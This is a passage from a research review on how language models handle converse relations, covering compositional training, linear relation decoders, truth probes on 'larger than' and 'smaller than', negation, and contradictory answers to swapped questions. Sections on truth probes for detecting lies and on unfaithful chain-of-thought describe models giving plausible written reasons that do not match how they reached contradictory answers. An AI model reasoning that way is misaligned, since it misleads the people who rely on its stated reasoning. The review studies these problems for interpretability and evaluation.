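When a model failed on a missing step, it often gave the destination of the other action, as if "right" meant "left". On the four rules where next-state training failed, 64% of its errors were of this kind. GPT-2 makes a similar mistake when it gives a later year in a sentence that needs an earlier one.

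### Why hiding the middle step helps

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simplified linear model. Each place s has a vector x_s, each action a has a matrix M_a, and a matrix U turns their product into a prediction. The model's prediction after taking action a from s is therefore UM_a x_s.

Compositional training asks for the result of action a followed by action b without showing the place in between. The model therefore computes UM_b M_a x_s. It also learns the second step on its own, starting from the intermediate place, as UM_b x_a(s), where a(s) is the place that a leads to. Both must give the same answer. The easiest way to achieve this is to make the vectors themselves match:

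M_a x_s = x_a(s).

The vector that comes out of a step is then the one the model uses for that place as an input. Now suppose the training data contain a step left from u and the step right that leads back. Applying the formula twice gives

M_R M_L x_u = M_R x_L(u) = x_u.

This holds for every place with such a round trip in the data. There are about a thousand places but only 32 dimensions in the linear model, so the vectors for these places will normally span the whole space. M_R M_L then leaves every vector in the space unchanged, so it is the identity matrix, I. After that, learning a new step left also determines the step right, by the argument given earlier for L and R.

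Next-state training does not push the model towards this solution, because it involves only single-step predictions. Multiplying every action matrix by any invertible matrix G and replacing U with UG⁻¹ would leave those predictions unchanged, but M_R M_L would become GM_R GM_L, which usually isn't the identity. If left and right are opposite rotations in a plane and G is a quarter turn, the product becomes −I, so moving left and then right would negate every vector.

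The trained linear models came close to these equations. The cosine similarity between M_R M_L and the identity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.87 after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. The compositional model has a mirrored mechanism in the sense used here, since each action matrix is nearly the inverse of the other. The argument explains why compositional training favours this solution but doesn't prove that training always reaches it.

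Transformers have no single matrix for each action, so Detkov and Thomson fitted one per action to each trained model. In the compositional transformers and the other nonlinear models, the fitted matrices also predicted the vectors for missing steps well, with a mean cosine of 0.89 in inverse worlds.

### Why successors transfer and parents do not

Detkov and Thomson also tried the method on pretrained language models. They took relations between people from Wikidata, gave about 512 people new names and fine-tuned four models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. One version of the training text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single facts, and training used ordinary next-token prediction.

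When the text named the middle person, the models got about 1% of the missing facts right, both for successor and predecessor and for grandparents. When the text left that person out, they got 45% right for successor and predecessor and 73% for grandparents. Neither version worked for parent and child. These averages come from one training run per model, so small differences could be due to chance, but a gap between 1% and 45% is unlikely to be.

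For successors, the shorter wording can produce round trips such as "Dana's successor's predecessor is Dana". Ma and colleagues relied on a similar sentence, about the wife of Alice's husband, to get their language model to reverse facts. A round trip is less informative for parents, because Ben's parent's child can be his sister Cleo.

The linear model shows why this matters. If a step to the parent produces the parent's vector, then

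M_parent x_Ben = x_Ann and M_parent x_Cleo = x_Ann.

Any matrix the model uses for "child" will then act on the same vector in both cases, so it can't produce Ben's vector in one and Cleo's in the other. The product of the two matrices therefore can't be the identity unless Ben and Cleo have the same vector.

Detkov and Thomson checked whether broken round trips really were the problem. They started with a family tree without branching, in which a small model could infer almost every missing fact, and added false facts about people's children. They chose the number of false facts so that round trips failed to the same extent as in a branching tree. Accuracy fell by similar amounts:

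| Chance of a second child | Accuracy in the branching tree | Accuracy with matching false facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 71% |
| 10% | 63% | 53% |
| 20% | 35% | 41% |
| 50% | 13% | 15% |

This supports their explanation, but the algebra accounts for only part of the failure. Half of the missing facts were about parents, and the overall score fell to 3% or less in the trees with the most branching, so the models mostly failed to infer parents as well as children there. The algebra doesn't explain the failure on parents, because every child in these trees has one parent, so going from a parent to a child and back always returns to the start.

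The problem arises when a model maps one person's vector to another's, and isn't inherent in converse relations. A bilinear score can rate both Ben and Cleo highly as Ann's children, and its transpose then rates Ann highly as the parent of each. Kim and colleagues gave each couple one son and one daughter, so we don't know whether training would find that solution in families with several sons or daughters.

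### Linear maps in pretrained models

Researchers looking for similar structures in pretrained models have mostly studied linear maps. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, introduced the method that Kim and colleagues later used for their linear probe. When GPT-J reads "Miles Davis plays the", it forms a vector s for Miles Davis in its middle layers and later a vector o from which it predicts "trumpet". The researchers measured how small changes in s affected o, averaged the results over eight examples of the relation and obtained a map

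o ≈ βWs + b,

where β corrects for the map's tendency to underestimate changes.

They tried linear maps on 47 relations. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For others, it failed. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear map reproduced more than 6% of those answers.

Hernandez and colleagues also inverted their maps. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", they calculated how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change:

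change in s = W†(o′ − o),

where o′ is the output vector for "guitar" and W† is an approximate inverse of W. Adding this change to the vector often changed the model's answer as intended.

W† maps an instrument to a musician, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it when someone asks who plays the trumpet. The researchers computed W† themselves and used it only to change answers in the original direction. Its input and output also don't fit the converse question. W† takes the vector with which the model is about to write "trumpet" and produces a vector for a musician whose name the model has just read. To answer a question about trumpeters, the model would have to read "trumpet" and write a name. Wang and Sun argue that models fail to connect an entity's role as input with its role as output.

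More recent work on categories has the same limit. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) fitted maps from an item to the category or region above it, such as Tokyo to Japan. They then used an approximate inverse of these maps to get a direction for each category, such as "part of Japan", in the item's vector space. They tested four models on places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

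These directions could identify the right category but didn't always control the model's answers. For organisms, they identified the category correctly in 90% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% in Qwen3 14B. Using them to change the category worked in 65% of cases in Llama but only 12% in Qwen.

Some edits had wider effects. After Sakata and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B to move the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. For place edits that should have changed all three levels, the model ranked the new answer above the old one in 30% of cases for the country, 56% for the region and 63% for the continent. But all these questions go from the city to the larger places that contain it. The researchers didn't ask for a city in Morocco. A country has many cities, so the direction for "part of Morocco" describes a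 typical member and doesn't identify a particular one.

A researcher may be able to fit a matrix even when the model contains none like it. Detkov and Thomson could check this in their linear models, because the true matrices are visible in the weights. The fitted matrices usually agreed with the true ones. In one case, however, a fitted matrix appeared to follow the rule M_a x_s = x_a(s) moderately well, with a cosine of 0.53, while the model's own matrix did not follow it at all (−0.01).

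Linear maps also may not represent individual relations at all. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these maps extract broad properties, such as the country that something is associated with, rather than distinct relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B. They built a general readout of what a subject's vector contains, without using information about the relation. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better a linear map tended to work for that relation (correlation 0.74). If a map for "plays the" mostly picks up an association with trumpets that is already present in the vector for Miles Davis, its inverse gives little information about how the model would get from trumpets to Miles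 Davis.

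## Truth probes on "larger than" and "smaller than"

A truth probe is a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a model asserts something it internally represents as false. But a probe trained only on "larger than" can get almost every "smaller than" statement wrong, because it may have learned which number is bigger instead of whether the statement is true. Training on both relations largely fixes this.

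### How to build a truth probe

The best-known experiments on this pair of relations are in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023, revised 2024). Marks and Tegmark wrote 1,980 statements such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and another 1,980 with "smaller". Each dataset contained every ordered pair of different numbers from 51 to 99, excluding multiples of ten. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the period that ends each statement, where the model has read all of it.

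Their simplest probe is the difference between two averages:

θ = (mean activation for true statements) − (mean activation for false statements).

The probe classifies a new statement by subtracting the dataset's overall mean from the statement's activation and taking the inner product with θ. It labels the statement "true" if the result is positive and "false" if it is negative.

The number statements help to rule out the possibility that such a probe detects only whether a text is likely. The original LLaMA-13B gave a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did poorly on these datasets.

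They also tested whether such directions affect what the model writes. They gave LLaMA-13B statements about Spanish words labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label. When the unlabelled statement was true, subtracting a truth direction from the activations at its end moved the model from favouring TRUE with 77% probability to favouring FALSE with 89%. A similar change at the end of the labelled statements had no effect, so the direction did not simply make the model write a particular label.

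### Right on one relation, wrong on the other

Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements using "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B, but along a common direction in the 70B model.

The opposite directions make sense if the probe has learned "the first number is bigger":

| Statement | Is the first number bigger? | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
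|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety-one is larger than fifty-two | Yes | True | True |
| Fifty-two is larger than ninety-one | No | False | False |
| Ninety-one is smaller than fifty-two | Yes | True | False |
| Fifty-two is smaller than ninety-one | No | False | True |

The probe scores 100% on "larger than" and 0% on "smaller than". It also assigns opposite labels to the statements in the top and bottom rows, even though they express the same fact.

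Adding more "larger than" statements would not help, because in that dataset a statement is true exactly when its first number is bigger. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of deception. In part of its data, the labels for truth and for the model's action split the examples in exactly the same way, so the supposedly separate truth and action probes were one probe scored against opposite labels.

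Marks and Tegmark explain the reversal with two features. One goes with truth in both datasets, and the other goes with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. A simplified version shows how their relative strength matters. Suppose each activation, after centring, is

x = a t u + b g v,

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and g is 1 if the first number is bigger and −1 if it isn't. The vectors u and v have length 1 and are at right angles, and a and b are the strengths of the two features. For "larger than", g always equals t, and for "smaller than" it always equals −t. The difference between the averages is therefore

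- 2(au + bv) for "larger than"
- 2(au − bv) for "smaller than".

The cosine of the angle between these directions is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

If b is three times a, the cosine is −0.8 and the directions are nearly opposite. If a and b are equal, the cosine is 0 and a probe trained on one relation doesn't help with the other. If a is three times b, the cosine is 0.8 and the probe transfers. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of statement cancels the v terms and leaves 2au, which points in the direction for truth.

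### What a reversed score says about the mechanism

For the three imaginary models at the start, a probe that was reliably wrong on the converse task suggested a mirrored mechanism. Reliable errors from a truth probe need a different interpretation, because the correct label can reverse while the model's internal result stays the same.

In the difference model, a positive result from the subtraction makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false, so a truth probe that reads this result and is trained on one relation would get the other backwards. The twin model reverses the order of subtraction for "smaller than", so a positive result means "true" for both relations and the probe would transfer. The lookup model uses unrelated tables, so the probe would have no systematic signal to use.

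A reversed truth probe could therefore indicate a shared comparison that the model hasn't yet combined with the word "smaller". The comparison direction in Qwen could be a signal of this kind. Successful transfer is less informative, since it could come from mirrored comparisons or a shared comparison that the model has already converted into a judgement of truth.

Even a perfect reversal doesn't prove that the model has compared the numbers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the statements, without a language model. The best classifier was 99% accurate on held-out "larger than" statements but got every "smaller than" statement wrong. It could reach 99% by giving each number one weight when it comes first and another when it comes second.

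Garg compared these wording-only scores with Marks and Tegmark's published results for LLaMA-2:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

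The 13B model's 7% is close to what wording alone would give. Its activations may contain the result of comparing the two numbers, but a probe could also compute that result from the numbers' sizes and positions.

In the 70B model, the "larger than" probe's 55% accuracy on "smaller than" is hardly better than guessing, although true and false statements separated along a common direction. Both findings can hold if a probe trained on one relation mixes that direction with an equally strong feature that reverses between relations, as when a equals b in the simplified model. Using a larger model removed the near-total reversal, but it didn't make the probe usable on "smaller than".

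### Training on both relations

A probe trained on both relations can't succeed by learning only whether the first number is bigger, since that would give the wrong answer half the time. The joint probe scored 97% on Spanish translations, which is good evidence that it found something more general. Statements such as "The Spanish word 'gato' means 'cat'" contain no numbers to compare, and Garg's wording-only classifier did no better than chance on them.

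This counts against one explanation Marks and Tegmark considered, that models represent the truth of different kinds of statement along entirely separate directions. But the Spanish test measures transfer to a new subject, not to a new converse relation. Nobody seems to have trained a probe on "larger than" and "smaller than" and tested it on another converse pair, such as "older than" and "younger than".

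A probe that generalises well may still find a direction with little influence on the model's answers. For city locations, adding negated statements to the training data gave directions that changed the original LLaMA-13B's answers more strongly. In LLaMA-2-13B, training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" gave directions that changed the answers less, despite the excellent transfer to Spanish. The common direction may capture something the model computes without being its main basis for choosing an answer.

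### Negation at different depths

Most later studies have tested negation instead of converses. Marks and Tegmark's number statements can't distinguish negation from the converse because the datasets don't include pairs of equal numbers, the only case in which "smaller than" and "not larger than" differ.

A probe could also rely on different features in the two kinds of sentences. In "The city of Paris is in France", it could use the association between Paris and France. That association remains in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false, so its relation to truth reverses. With "larger than" and "smaller than", the feature whose relation to truth reverses is the order of the two numbers. A model could therefore overcome one problem without overcoming the other.

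Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a truth probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about cities, then tested it on negated ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every true statement below every false one.

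From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. They recovered in the middle layers, where a probe trained on plain statements also worked well on negated ones.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the other about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the non-reversing direction explained more. In the simplified model, this means b starts larger than a and ends smaller.

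Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and eventually aligned. These results suggest that the model first represents something like "these names go together" and only later whether the whole statement is true.

In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth direction fitted only to plain statements reversed on negated ones, even though the same layer also contained a usable general direction. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reports that the first direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

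No one seems to have traced "larger than" and "smaller than" through the layers in the same detail. The reversal might disappear in later layers for these statements than for cities, because a model can recall where Paris is but has to compare 91 with 52. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable later for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" than for simple facts, but they didn't test numerical comparisons.

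### Negation in larger models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

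The trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also examined only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used layer 13, close to the depth where Poulis and colleagues found the reversing and general directions equally strong. Some of the failures may therefore have come from probing too early a layer.

In Marks and Tegmark's published scores, transfer doesn't simply improve with model size either. Accuracy for probes trained on plain city statements and tested on negated ones fell from 75% in the 13B model to 37% in the 70B model, while accuracy for those trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" rose from 7% to 55%. These opposite trends within one family of models are a good reason not to use negation as a stand-in for a converse.

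Bao and colleagues also tested statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on single statements, both plain and negated, generalised to these joined statements on all the topics, although they did better with "and" on several. Joining statements changes their logical structure but doesn't swap the two things being related, so these results provide little evidence about converses.

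### One direction for truth, or several?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested whether a truth direction found on one task works on very different tasks. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes transferred poorly to other tasks. Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem.

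Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, were more optimistic. They found that Llama-3.3-70B has general truth directions alongside specialised ones. Probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but not to cases where the model changed its answer to please a user.

They also made a dataset that began with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and counted true statements as lies because those statements violated the instruction. A probe trained on this data scored only about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each domain.

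The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues included each test domain in the joint training, while Azizian and colleagues' most demanding test left the target task out. One paper also studied judging whether a given statement is true, while the other studied predicting whether one's own answer is correct. Neither tested converses or simple negation. Together they show why success after training on both members of a pair is weaker evidence than success on a pair left out of training.

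Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction, w_A, with that of a probe trained on the target domain, w_B:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how they vary together. This measure ignores differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. For a converse pair it could help explain a failure, but it can't replace a test on the other relation, because computing w_B already requires labelled examples of that relation.

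### Before trusting a probe on the other relation

The most useful test combines both orders of the numbers with both relation words, as in the four statements about 91 and 52. A truth probe's output should stay the same when the relation and the order both change, and flip when only one does. Adding equal numbers would also show whether the probe treats "smaller than" as "not larger than".

If the probe scores far below chance on the other relation, reversing its sign will make it accurate there, but won't make it a truth probe. The tester would still have to know which relation each statement used, and the probe's output would show which number is bigger. Training on both relations works better, as long as the test numbers don't appear in the training data. If they do, the probe may be relying on familiar words. Garg's wording-only classifier is an easy way to check how much of the score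 those words could explain.

Testers should also repeat the test at several layers and with the prompts they intend to use. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular, in some layers, to the direction found without the added text. A probe that works for both relations when statements appear alone could therefore fail when the same statements appear inside a question.

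A probe meant to explain how the model reaches its answers also has to pass an intervention test. Moving the activations along the probe's direction should make the model more likely to accept both "Ninety-one is smaller than fifty-two" and "Fifty-two is larger than ninety-one". If the change affects only one statement, or makes the model more likely to accept one and less likely to accept the other, the probe hasn't found a truth signal that the model uses for both relations.

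## The same question asked from both ends

"Is Buffalo larger than Lota?" and "Is Lota larger than Buffalo?" depend on the same two areas, so a model that can answer one should be able to answer the other. The reversal curse, in which a model knows a fact in only one direction, can't explain why a model answers yes to both. In the largest test of such questions, every model contradicted itself at least occasionally. One likely cause is a preference for a particular answer, which can override a correct comparison. Contradictions are therefore weak evidence that a model uses separate mechanisms for the two questions.

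### Parents and children in one sentence

Efeoglu and Paschke tested five open models on 5,457 sentences, using 27 relation labels. Each question names two things in a sentence, and the model chooses the relation from one to the other. The options are the right relation, its converse and an unrelated relation. For a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, they are "child", "father" and "followed by". The sentence states the relation, so the model doesn't have to recall it.

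They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines two kinds of error for each label and then averages the labels equally, however common they are. The benchmark calls one item in each sentence the head and the other the tail. These are the scores on sentences from FewRel, one of its two sources, with and without a description of each relation:

| Model | Head to tail | Tail to head | Head to tail, with descriptions | Tail to head, with descriptions |
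|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 52.9% | 32.0% | 67.5% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6% | 47.7% | 40.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 2.7% | 24.9% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3% | 2.0% | 14.4% | 11.8% |

Efeoglu and Paschke scored each pair of relations separately and found averages on FewRel of 35.0 for head to tail and 54.1 for tail to head. A smaller gap remained when they replaced the names with XXX and YYY, so familiarity with the people can't explain all of the difference.

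On sentences from TekGen, the other source, the two averages were almost equal, at 56.4 and 54.6. Yet the two directions of each pair differed by 43 points on average. Some pairs were much easier in one direction and some in the other, so these differences cancelled out in the overall averages.

### A problem with the answer key

The benchmark gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, which makes sense if the question means "What is Aage to Niels?" But under the description of "child", the subject has the object as a child, so if Aage is the subject, Niels would be his child. The description of "father" is "male parent of the subject", which fits Niels. A model that follows the descriptions should therefore answer "father", and the benchmark will mark it wrong.

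This conflict lowers scores, but it doesn't produce a gap between directions unless something else is also going on:

| How the model answers | From Aage to Niels (key: "child") | From Niels to Aage (key: "father") |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the question as the key does | Right | Right |
| Follows the descriptions | Wrong | Wrong |
| Says "father" both times | Wrong | Right |
| Says "child" both times | Right | Wrong |

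A model biased toward one word would show a large gap even if it had learned both directions equally well. The Bohr sentence contains "father" but not "child", so a model biased toward repeating recent words would score higher from Niels to Aage, as Llama did.

If the rest of the key follows the same convention, a preference for "father" and "mother" could create a gap of up to 29 points, more than the 19 observed. FewRel contributes seven pairs of relations, including child/father and child/mother, and each pair counts for a seventh of the average. The 29-point figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the models always gave the parent as the answer.

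Llama's 43-point gap is harder to explain this way because it comes from prompts without descriptions. The conflicting definition can't have caused it, although the phrase "from Aage to Niels" is still ambiguous. Adding the descriptions reduced the gap to 3 points by raising one score and lowering the other. Efeoglu and Paschke scored the directions separately, but counting how often a model gave the same word for both questions about a sentence would show how much of the gap came from a preference for one word.

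A second test with family facts in the prompt also leaves the role of converses unclear. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten facts about an 11-person family and asked for all the other relations. The error rate was 2.0% for o4-mini, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 68.6% for Llama-3-8B. Most mistakes involved in-laws or a person's gender, which a model can get wrong even if it reverses "parent" correctly.

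### Redefining a relation in the prompt

ConvRe, an older benchmark from *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023), tests whether a model can follow an instruction to read a relation backwards. It uses 1,240 facts covering 17 relations, and some prompts reverse the relation's definition. For example, a prompt might define "(x, has part, y)" to mean that y has a part called x. The answer to "(?, has part, hilt)" would normally be something that has a hilt, such as a sword, but under this definition it is a part of the hilt.

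When the test text was not reworded, every model did worse with reversed definitions than with normal ones. Larger models tended to do better on the normal definitions and worse on the reversed ones, where GPT-4 scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models are more strongly biased toward a phrase's usual meaning, and that this bias overrides the prompt.

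A score that far below chance means GPT-4 could tell the two directions apart but usually chose the ordinary one. The models also relied on matching words. Accuracy on reversed relations fell when the researchers reworded the correct option so that it no longer repeated the phrase from the definition. These results describe models from 2023 and concern an unusual definition of "has part" more than the ordinary use of "part of".

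### Reasons for contradictory answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinarily worded questions. The questions compared little-known books, films, people and places by properties such as length, date and latitude. Each of the 4,834 pairs of questions swaps the two items, so one answer should be yes and the other no. The models answered each question ten times, writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before each answer.

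To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points on that kind of question.
- The question it did worse on had the opposite answer to the one it favoured.

The conditions exclude many occasional mistakes. These are the rates for 12 of the 16 models and settings:

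| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

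The written reasons often looked plausible on their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated *The Great Hunt* longer than *House of Leaves* in answer to one question, and *House of Leaves* longer in answer to the reversed question. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages for both questions, but it usually put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages for the first and always at about 600 for the second.

In other cases the model's argument changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the Salar is south of the river, it often answered no, on the grounds that places on different continents can't be compared this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes reasoned correctly about two places in Syria until the last step, then gave the wrong yes-or-no answer.

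Some contradictions may come from ambiguous questions. A manual check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. This is higher than the most consistent models' total contradiction rates, so ambiguity could account for many of their contradictions, but it can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%. That model also contradicted itself on 9.06% of a new set of location questions designed to be less ambiguous.

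A low rate of unfaithful pairs can also mean that a model declined to answer. With a short thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one unclear answer or refusal on 27.1% of the questions. With a much longer budget, that share fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%.

### Contradictions in newer models

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from opposites, such as "approve" and "oppose", rather than converses. Sakhawat and colleagues tested event order using converses and some newer models, but they didn't ask for the two directions separately.

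Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma, and separately whether they opposed it. Huang listed "yes" first in some prompts and "no" first in others, to separate a preference for a word from a preference for a position in the list. Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, to see whether a model preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed.

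On the yes-or-no questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last. With neutral labels, it had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for affirming. An audit that only reversed the yes-or-no question would therefore have missed Luna's bias.

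When the same models rated the actions on numerical scales, their ratings were fairly stable across 24 versions of the question. The yes-or-no format seems to have distorted judgments that were otherwise consistent for most dilemmas.

The size of the bias varies a lot between tests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures it by asking whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable:

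bias = P(yes to "wrong") + P(yes to "acceptable") − 1.

The bias is zero for a model that always says yes to exactly one of the two. On the moral questions, it was at most 6.6 percentage points in either direction. When the prompt pressured the model with a fairly confident opinion, the bias on arithmetic questions moved 13.5 points towards "no".

### An answer bias on top of a comparison

A simple model shows why contradictory answers don't imply separate comparisons. Suppose a model compares X and Y once and gets a result d, which is positive if X is bigger. It then adds a fixed preference b for saying yes. The log-odds of "yes" are

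- d + b for "Is X bigger than Y?"
- −d + b for "Is Y bigger than X?"

If b is 2, the probabilities depend on how clear the comparison is:

| Result of the comparison, d | Yes to "Is X bigger than Y?" | Yes to "Is Y bigger than X?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 2% |

In the top row, the model will usually answer yes to both questions, even though it uses the same correct comparison for both. In the bottom row, it has the same bias, but its answers almost never contradict each other. Contradictions should therefore be most common for close values and little-known items, the cases Arcuschin and colleagues selected.

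Probes trained by Arcuschin and colleagues give some support to this picture. Before Llama-3.3-70B wrote any reasoning, a probe on its activations could partly predict how often the model would say yes to a given kind of question. At the best layer and position, the probe explained about 67% of the variation in that rate for properties left out of its training. The researchers did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed too.

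*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports an experiment that did intervene. In one example, the prompt for Qwen 2.5 1.5B described a sports car that was older than a jeep, and a jeep that was older than a wagon. The model originally answered that the sports car was not the newest. After the researchers steered its activations towards "yes", it still wrote, correctly, that the sports car was older than the wagon, but wrongly concluded that the sports car was plausibly the newest. In other examples, steering made the model state false premises, as Gemini did with its page counts.

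Another way to find the source of a contradiction is to hide the question while the model gathers information. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) asked models that take images and text whether two objects had the same colour or material, and then whether they were different. The direct answers contradicted each other on 31.4% of the questions. When the models described the objects without seeing the question, and a fixed rule worked out the answer from the descriptions, the rate fell to 3.4%. The models could usually get the information they needed from the images, so most contradictions arose when they turned that information into an answer.

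The format of the question also matters. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models favoured negative answers more in yes-or-no questions than in multiple-choice versions with the same content. Models can also favour one relation over its converse. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), most of six models tended towards "more" when they got a comparison wrong, even when no word in the prompt suggested it. A model with this bias could do well on questions whose answer is "more" and badly on those whose answer is "less" without having two separate mechanisms.

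### When a model doesn't compare

Some contradictions may arise because the model never compares the two items. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and also asked for the length of each river. The models' own figures put the two items in the right order more often than their direct answers did.

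The order in which the question named the items was the strongest shortcut. Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on order, fame and word associations predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. Larger models relied more on their figures, and so did models of all sizes when they wrote out their reasoning.

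So the same model might compare the lengths of two well-known rivers but choose between two obscure ones by their position in the question. Whether it uses the same mechanism for "longer" and "shorter" could then depend on which rivers are in the question.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked about each pair of items in both orders and with both words, such as "larger" and "smaller", but counted contradictions only between questions that used the same word. Their questions could test sharing better than the contradiction rate does. In the simple model, half the difference between the two log-odds gives d, and the preference for yes cancels out. Researchers could calculate d separately from the "larger" and "smaller" questions and compare the two values for each pair. As with the lengths of 110 cm and 1.2 m, mismatched errors would count against a fully shared comparison, but matching errors could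 also come from two separate comparisons that used the same mistaken page count.

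## What an audit of one direction shows about the other

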